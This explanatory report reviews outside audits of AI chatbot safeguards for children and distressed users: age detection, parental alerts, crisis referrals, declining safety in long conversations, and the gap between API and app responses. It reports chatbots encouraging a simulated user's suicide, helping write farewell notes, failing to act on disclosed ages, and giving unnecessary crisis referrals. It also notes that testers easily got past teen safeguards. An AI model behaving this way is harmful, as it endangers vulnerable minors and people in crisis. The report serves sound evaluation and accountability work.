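*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could recognise children from conversation alone, and what they did next. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, although Google made an exception for parent-supervised accounts.

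In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations, of which 720 imitated children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school year, while others gave only indirect clues, such as homework questions or favourite television programmes. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age.

When the child's age was explicit, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of short conversations and 99% of guesses in longer ones. They guessed correctly only 19% of the time after a single hint and 42% after a series of six. No chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 conversations. In two of them, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult but didn't mention parental consent.

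The researchers used the chatbots without logging in, so there was no account for a company to restrict. They also didn't test protections for teenagers, the focus of most recent fixes. But the audit shows that the software can often recognise a child who gives their age, and the researchers built a prototype that acted on this information.

That matters legally because the main US children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies to general-audience services that know they are collecting data from a child under 13. Under FTC guidance, a child's own statement of their age can sometimes count as knowledge.

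### Age prediction and its mistakes

In testing, OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Minors misclassified this way would get the adult version.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never moved an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that an age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The seven-day test therefore can't show that age prediction never works, but a distressed 13-year-old could come to harm within a week.

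The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them paying subscribers, who were placed in the teen version. Some users objected to proving their age with a selfie. It's unclear from these complaints how common the error is, but even a low rate could affect many people because most users are adults.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system catches 88 of them. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults, a rate invented for this example, 45 adults will be placed in the teen version, where they will make up about a third of users. Such errors might make a company hesitate to make the system stricter.

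None of these tests covers the age checks that Character.AI introduced with its block on minors. An earlier Common Sense Media assessment, described in *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*, found that testers could easily get past the app's safeguards for teenagers. That is a poor result for Character.AI's separate model for minors, but it doesn't show whether the later block works.

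### Parental controls and reminders

In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) tested ChatGPT's first parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports that some safeguards worked but describes problems with age assurance, delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases within the chat. TechRepublic noted that the test predates ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has since joined FOSI, according to FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*, so any later test by the group would be less independent.

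Common Sense Media, which runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support the next month. A year later, the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens "Unacceptable Risk" overall. The institute had added new tests and merged the two earlier assessments, so the new rating doesn't mean that the product became more dangerous. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), but it also campaigns for stricter rules.

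The institute found that newly linked parent and teen accounts produced no parental alerts. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute replied that it had linked some of the accounts earlier than that, and those didn't produce alerts either.

Accounts with weeks of history produced a few alerts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 541 prompts that child psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, and received two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, 251 such prompts also produced two alerts, both within an hour. A parent doesn't need an alert for every message. The faster delivery is encouraging, but two alerts are too few to show how reliable the system is.

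In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute's experts Torney and Radesky asked how many families had linked their accounts and how often alerts failed. When the institute published its assessment in October 2026, OpenAI had not released safety data for each feature.

Other features were visible but had little effect. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens. When they asked it to do their homework with Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder to use that mode in 91% of runs, but it completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. The harm here is minor, but this is an unusually clear example of a cosmetic fix.

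The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, led to another visible safeguard, a web form for reporting harmful content. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and used the form to submit 20 reports about ChatGPT's replies. Only one got a response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, but a complaint form has little value if the company rarely answers.

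### The same prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens

The institute also compared ChatGPT's replies to 201 prompts before and after the August 2026 launch. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that each prompt needed a crisis resource. The table shows the share of replies that included each kind of help.

| Content of reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
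| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advice to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in the first row could easily be chance. The larger drop in hotline referrals is more worrying, although the change varied by subject. The share fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Nearly every ChatGPT reply before the launch contained a question, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards.

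The institute's clinical reviewers still thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play both before and after the launch, so the new version did not cause those refusals. The underlying model may also have changed between July and September. The institute did not measure how closely its scorers agreed.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline information appearing to users under 18. Both findings could be true, because unnecessary referrals also increase how often hotline information appears. In the institute's test, 27 of 30 questions about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) produced a crisis resource that the experts thought unnecessary. A more useful figure would be the share of teenagers needing a referral who got one.

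### Have newer models become safer?

The companies report large improvements. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

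Some outside tests also show progress. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when they urged the user to seek support in the same reply.

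Some companies have made more progress than others. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that in a simulated psychosis test by researchers in New York and London, Grok encouraged the user's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs. Results also depend on the method. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes 810 simulated conversations in which newer models generally behaved better, but Stanford researchers who replayed real conversations that had gone badly found no steady improvement in newer models.

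The Stanford test also showed that comparing replayed conversations with the originals can mislead. The old model, GPT-4o, behaved much better in the replay than it had in the original conversations, most of which had also used GPT-4o. The researchers had selected those conversations because they were harmful, so a replay was likely to look better even without a fix.

### After the first referral

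Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each of 2,550 conversations, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and declined outside help for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one.

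In all five pairs of successive versions, the newer model stopped recommending help sooner than the older one did. The two OpenAI pairs showed the largest declines, of about half. Repeating a referral isn't necessarily better care, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models nearly always did. Only 2% of replies that urged outside help also asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, a standard step in suicide-prevention training.

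The New York and California laws require a referral but don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses it. The study also doesn't show that those laws made first referrals so common, since OpenAI says ChatGPT was already referring Adam Raine to help before either law took effect.

### Do long conversations still weaken safeguards?

People don't always state their distress in one clear message. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* tested how assistants respond to signs of distress in more than 7,400 conversations designed with three mental health support workers. A user asked for everyday help over 21 messages and mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time. The table shows how often the final reply met the support workers' standard.

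| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. They hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out, so the fall in performance is a real weakness. Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so the test measures the effect of gradual disclosure separately from that of length.

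Common Sense Media also said in 2025 that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations". Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice, found the same decline and reported that almost all models struggled with subtle signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Slingshot, which sells a rival mental health chatbot, reached a similar conclusion about subtle prompts in a study covered by MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026). The agreement between Mpathic and Slingshot is more persuasive because they have different commercial interests.

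Long conversations therefore probably still weaken safeguards, though less in some models than in others. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages over several weeks, far beyond the 21 in the support workers' test.

### Testing the app or the model

Both Nepal and colleagues' study and the support workers' study used direct connections to the models, without the extra safeguards of a consumer app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much responses can differ between direct connections and consumer apps. In March 2026, they put 30 questions to five chatbots 100 times each by both routes. Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question.

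For the most dangerous questions, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through direct access and 4.6% through the consumer apps. In the next category, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. The apps' extra safeguards seem to prevent many dangerous answers, so tests of the model alone may make products such as ChatGPT look less safe than they are.

A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model won't automatically get those safeguards. Its users could face the higher rates unless it adds its own protections.

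### What happens to users

None of these tests followed real users after a conversation to see whether a fix had reduced injuries, deaths or crisis contacts. Surveys record harm that users report, but they don't isolate the effect of a fix. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a British survey in which 20% of adults who had used chatbots for their mental health said the chatbots had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

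The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional harms that correlate with chatbot use, and finds that the scientific evidence on minors is limited. Better evidence would require a comparison group. OpenAI could have had one because it introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so it could have compared teenagers who got the new version early with those still waiting.

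The groups would have to be very large. If one teenager in 1,000 contacts a crisis service each month and the fix prevents a fifth of the crises behind those contacts, a study would need roughly 350,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot company could assemble such groups, but outside researchers would need its help. The results would also need careful interpretation, because a good referral should increase contacts with crisis services even as it reduces injuries.

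### Where barred teenagers go

Teenagers barred from one app could turn to a less protected one, such as Grok. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok did a poor job of identifying users under 18 and often generated sexual or violent material. Herlin reported in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models failed nearly half of the child-safety scenarios on average and that results differed between providers. These tests show that riskier alternatives exist but don't measure how many teenagers moved to them.

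The effect of blocking teenagers from a chatbot depends on how many switch to another app and how dangerous that app is. In an invented example, if 30% switch to an app that is twice as dangerous, total harm falls by 40%, instead of the 100% it would fall if nobody switched. If 60% switch, harm rises by 20%. This assumes that the teenagers who switch were at average risk. The most attached users may be both more vulnerable and more likely to switch, which would make the result worse. Australia's eSafety Commissioner could measure some of this switching by repeating its survey of children's chatbot use.

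### Sorting the fixes

The table's categories for fixes are provisional because the tests include no injury data. A fix counts as "substantive" if outside testers found far fewer harmful replies or found that the chatbot consistently refused to give them. The pressures listed came before the fix but didn't necessarily cause it.

| Fix | Earlier pressure | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
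| Newer models' handling of explicit suicide risk | Wrongful-death suits, FTC inquiry, press coverage | Far less explicit encouragement of suicide | Substantive |
| ChatGPT's refusal of sexual role-play with teenagers | Unclear, as it predates ChatGPT for Teens | Consistent refusal of explicit requests | Substantive |
| Crisis referrals | Lawsuits, New York and California laws | 99.7% in first replies, but newer versions stop sooner | Partial |
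| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Raine suit, attorneys general's letter | None on new accounts, a few on older ones | Partial |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Raine suit, FTC inquiry, Senate hearing | Misses about 12% of minors | Partial |
| Character.AI's separate model for minors | Garcia suit, press coverage | Testers easily got past teen safeguards | Partial at most |
| Crisis support in ChatGPT for Teens | Florida and private suits | No overall gain in referrals, fewer hotlines | Cosmetic |
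| ChatGPT's break reminders | Suits against Character.AI | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts | Cosmetic |
| Bans on under-13s | COPPA | No blocks in 720 logged-out conversations | Cosmetic |
| OpenAI's EU reporting form | Digital Services Act | 19 of 20 reports unanswered | Cosmetic |
| Character.AI's block on minors and age checks | Lawsuits, FTC inquiry, Senate bill, Australian notices | No result in these tests | Unknown |
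| Nomi's instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm | Australian notices | No result in these tests | Unknown |

The "cosmetic" verdict on ChatGPT for Teens applies only to its crisis support. More replies recommended talking to a trusted adult, which may help some teenagers more than a hotline number would. Character.AI's block could be the most effective fix in the table if its age checks work and few teenagers move elsewhere.
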